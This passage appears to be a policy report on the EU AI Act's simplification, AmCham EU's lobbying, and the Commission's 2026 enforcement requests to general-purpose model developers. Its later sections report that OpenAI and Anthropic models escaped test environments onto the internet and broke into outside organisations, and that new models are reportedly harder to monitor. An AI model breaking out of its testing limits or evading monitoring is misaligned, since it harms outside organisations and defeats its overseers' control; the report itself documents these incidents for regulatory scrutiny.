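AmCham EU got the high-risk delay it had sought, but not the extra time it wanted on labelling. The associations had asked for 12 months instead of the six the Commission had proposed, but the legislators shortened the Commission's proposed period, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. The associations partly succeeded on product safety. Under the new law, the Act does not apply directly to machinery, and the Commission can limit the Act for products such as medical devices and toys where existing safety law has similar requirements.

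The Omnibus also clarified the AI Office's responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model when one company provides both, as Google does with the Gemini assistant. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including law enforcement and financial institutions.

Even some critics who consider the Act too demanding were unimpressed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought that Brussels had only gained time. The criticism is fair where the requirements for high-risk systems stay the same but start later. It is less fair to AmCham EU's request, since the Chamber had wanted extra time while the standards were missing.

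### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it first used them later that month. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said it had sent formal requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models, but did not name them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). The Commission asked how the companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give external evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Industry had fought external evaluation harder than any other measure during the drafting.

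The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It approached developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Because these duties come from the Act, a company could not avoid the questions by refusing to sign the Code.

A company must answer a formal request. If it does not, the Commission can send another, and fine the company if it still does not respond. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or require a provider to take particular measures.

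Guidance on the Code was still appearing after enforcement had begun. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission's digital department published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report concentrates on the measure that requires companies to define and allocate four such responsibilities, because that measure most needed clarification. This gives some support to the 2025 complaint that the Code was unclear, but the report concerns only one of many commitments, and signatories did not have to wait for it before assigning the work.

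The most serious cases so far involve OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole Code. In the summer of 2026 they disclosed that their models had reached the internet during tests and broken into outside organisations. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission had sent both companies requests for information.

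In November the Commission asked for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations may follow in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission said publicly that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

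Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, which happened while the models were being tested. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, but the duty to assess systemic risks extends to a model's development. People familiar with the Commission's preparations told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

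In the July 2025 paper, AmCham EU asked for a research exemption that would extend beyond purely scientific work to "all commercial purposes". It made the request a year before the incidents and did not discuss testing dangerous capabilities. Still, such a broad exemption could have strengthened the companies' argument that the AI Office has no authority over what happens inside their laboratories.

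The Chamber has made no known comment on the requests for information or the possible investigations. Members of its digital committee met European parliamentarians in Strasbourg on 24 and 25 November 2026. AmCham EU listed a proposed law on cloud computing and AI development, the Digital Omnibus and the revision of the Cybersecurity Act as the topics.
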